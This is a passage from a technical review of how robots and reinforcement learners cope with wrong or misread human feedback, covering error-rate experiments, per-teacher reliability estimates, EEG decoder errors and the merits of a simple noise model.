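If half of all good-or-bad labels are wrong at random, they carry no information, so more feedback can't help. At lower error rates, the robot can learn if it gets enough labels. *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions* reports how many steps training took in two simulated tasks where the robot received feedback on every step. The figures are nearly worst cases, since 99% of the 1,000 training sessions finished within the number of steps shown. The last column is a theoretical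 comparison based on how much information a label with that error rate can carry.

| Wrong feedback | Steps to learn sorting | Steps to learn a maze | Labels needed in theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 503 | 393 | – |
| 10% | 892 | 871 | 1.9 times as many |
| 30% | 4,065 | 5,681 | 8.4 times as many |
| 50% | not learned | not learned | no number is enough |

In the sorting task, the number of steps grew by factors of 1.8 and 8.1. This is very close to what the theory predicts, though the match may be partly luck because the theory doesn't describe near-worst cases. In the maze, the factors were higher, at 2.2 and 14. The robot always learned at an error rate of 30%, but it might need thousands of judgements, more than most people have the patience to give.

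Advice with several options can remain useful at a higher error rate. When half of the simulated instructions were wrong, the right instruction was still the most common one in each state, because the errors were spread over the alternatives. The sorting robot still learned in every session, but more slowly than from feedback without instructions. Instructions sped up learning when no more than about 30% of them were wrong.

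*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* found much less tolerance for wrong advice. A simulated robot had to wipe a table and move a cup out of the way, and an adviser told it what to do a quarter of the time. When 75% or 80% of the advice was right, the robot did about as well as a robot with no adviser. At 95%, it did about as well as with perfect advice.

The difference probably arose because the cleaning robot acted on each piece of advice at once instead of collecting several opinions first, and a wrong action could end the attempt with a penalty. If an attempt takes 20 steps with advice on a quarter of them, the robot receives no bad advice in only 36% of attempts at 80% accuracy, compared with 78% at 95% accuracy. When the advice was poor, a robot that followed it only a quarter of the time did better than one that always followed it.

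Moreira, Rivas and colleagues (2020) similarly warn in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Feedback in a Human-Robot Environment* that a robot may learn better alone than with inconsistent advice. In their method, the trainer advises the robot only for the first 100 steps. They chose early advice to compare human and artificial trainers fairly, but stopping after 100 steps also limits how long a bad adviser can do damage.

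The simulated teachers in the sorting, maze and cleaning experiments made their mistakes at random, so the tolerance figures probably overstate how much error a robot can handle from a teacher who repeats the same wrong label.

### One consistency value per teacher

Policy shaping needs a value for C before the teacher has said anything. Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, let the robot estimate C separately for each teacher while it learns. The robot also receives a task reward, and the method uses what it has learned from that reward to check the feedback. If an action has received h₊ positive and h₋ negative labels, and P is the current probability that the action is the best one,

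estimated C = (P × h₊ + (1 − P) × h₋) / (h₊ + h₋)

Suppose an action has eight positive labels and two negative ones. If the robot's experience gives the action a 90% chance of being best, the first estimate of C is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. If its experience gives the action only a 10% chance, the estimate is 0.26, and the robot begins to treat the teacher's labels as reversed. The method starts from C = 0.5, where feedback has no effect, so the robot's experience alone determines P in the first estimate. The method then recalculates P with the feedback included and repeats the process. Finally, it averages the estimates over the states and actions the robot encounters to get one number per teacher.

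Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man with eight simulated teachers whose true C values ranged from 0.2 to 0.9. The estimates converged to the true values, and the robot learned faster than when C was fixed at 0.8 for every teacher. A teacher with a C of 0.2 was about as useful as one with a C of 0.8, because the robot learned to reverse her labels. With a single teacher, fixing C at the wrong value severely impaired learning.

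The averaging step hides state-dependent errors. If a teacher is always right in 90% of situations and always wrong in the rest, her estimated C should settle near 0.9. In one of the bad situations, three identical labels then give the wrong answer a probability of 0.999, compared with 0.93 if the designer had fixed C at 0.7. Her accuracy elsewhere makes the robot give more weight to her wrong labels. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating C for groups of states as future work, so that the robot could detect a teacher who is unreliable only in certain situations.

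The method can adapt if a teacher becomes more or less reliable, because a decay factor of 0.98 keeps new estimates from losing all their influence. It doesn't adapt as well to a change of criterion, because the counts of positive and negative labels don't decay. If the robot's experience still favours the fast route, 20 approvals and 10 disapprovals lead the method to estimate the teacher's C at about 0.67. Even with that lower value, the formula gives her old opinion a probability of 99.9%, so the robot would treat her change of mind as errors and not act on it.

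*Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on the same basic formula and still defines C as the probability that a trainer gives the right feedback.

### When the robot misreads the teacher

Some errors in a robot's data arise when a microphone, camera or program gets a teacher's signal wrong, even though the teacher judged correctly and signaled clearly. *Errors in Human-Robot Interactions and Their Effects on Robot Learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2020) studied two such errors with eight people. Each person gestured to a robot arm, and the arm had to learn which movement went with each gesture. The feedback came from a program (the decoder) that checked each person's brain activity, measured with electrodes on the scalp, for a pattern that appears when someone notices a mistake. The robot received −0.25 if the decoder found the pattern and +1 otherwise.

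The sensor recorded the wrong gesture in about 6% of trials. The decoder misread the person's reaction in 23% of trials when the robot started without prior knowledge, and in 13% when it had already practised a few gestures.

A sensor error and a decoder error could cancel each other. Say a person gestures left, but the sensor records "right" and the arm moves right. The person notices a mistake, but the decoder misses it, so the robot is rewarded for moving right when the sensor reads "right", which is the correct lesson.

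These errors weren't evenly spread either. With practised robots, false alarms made up 8.9% of all trials and justified criticism 8.7%, so about half of the criticism was wrong. The decoder gave a false alarm on only about one in ten correct actions, but by then nearly all the robot's actions were correct, so there were few real mistakes to criticize. A learner that used the overall accuracy of 87% as its C, and initially assumed even odds that an action was correct, would have given this criticism far too much weight.

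Misreadings can also persist. Some participants first gestured "right" with an open hand but later closed the hand before finishing, without realizing it. In the robot's data, a closed hand otherwise went with "forward". The participants still meant "right", but the data now showed them behaving differently.

The participants also introduced a fourth gesture, usually after 30 of the 90 trials. After that, robots with prior practice made slightly more mistakes, though the increase could be due to chance, and robots without it made fewer. Kim and colleagues conclude that learning from scratch is less affected by such changes. That may be right, but the unpractised robots were still improving on the old gestures, which could have hidden mistakes caused by the new one.

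The study can't show how often participants misjudged the robot. Kim and colleagues checked the decoder's output against film of the gestures, so if someone missed a wrong movement, the analysis would have counted the miss as a decoder error. They considered such misses rare because the task was simple and participants said they had seldom missed an action.

The robot's misreadings of its teacher do resemble the garbled feedback that Griffith and colleagues originally had in mind. A designer can often deal with these errors without modelling the teacher, by showing her what the robot perceived. In the real-robot test of *Interactively shaping robot behaviour with unlabeled human instructions*, a screen on the robot's head displayed the instruction and the reward it had registered, and the teacher could correct a wrong instruction. This wouldn't help a teacher who is mistaken about the task,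 because the screen would show the instruction or reward she meant to give.

### What the simple model does well

One advantage of a model with a single error rate and a fixed criterion is that it needs little data. A researcher needs about 84 judgements with known right answers to estimate an error rate of about 30% with a standard error of five percentage points. Estimating a separate rate for each of the 12 states in the weight-sorting task would take about 1,000 such judgements, and doing so for the 648 states of the cocktail task would take over 54,000.

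With less data, a richer model may find patterns that aren't there. Suppose a teacher is right 70% of the time in every state and gives five labels in each of 12 states. By chance, she will be wrong more often than right in two states on average. A learner that treated this as state-dependent error and reversed her labels there would make its data worse. REPaIR made a related mistake by reversing correct criticism of harmless detours. A filter such as RIME, which rejects surprising labels, may discard labels that reflect a new preference along with the noisy ones.

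If mistakes are independent, the simple model is fairly safe. In eight simulated tests, some with sparse or faulty feedback, policy shaping given the right C never did clearly worse than a robot without a teacher, while each of the three rival methods did clearly worse in at least one test. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) describes the approach as validated on human trainers. This is true of the learning results in the Pac-Man study, but not of the assumption that mistakes are independent.

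Several of the human studies support this defence. The Pac-Man programs, the grid robot and the simulated robots of Christiano and colleagues all learned from people under very simple assumptions about error. In each case, though, something else limited the damage from people's errors. The Pac-Man programs also had the game's score, and the grid robot chose among candidate tasks that it could express in its formal language. Christiano and colleagues had removed a penalty for something people couldn't see, which likely removed a source of persistent error.

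The simple model poorly describes the button and web-page studies, where some people's labels shifted too far in one direction for slips to explain. It also can't represent people's changing standards in the dog and coloured-shape studies, or the features they repeatedly overlooked in the can-moving task.

Cobot isn't evidence for or against the standard noise model, because the researchers measured neither errors nor changes in what people wanted. The weight-sorting task is evidence against the model, since people's advice was unreliable mainly on the choice of box, and the robot relied on its own reward to learn the rule.
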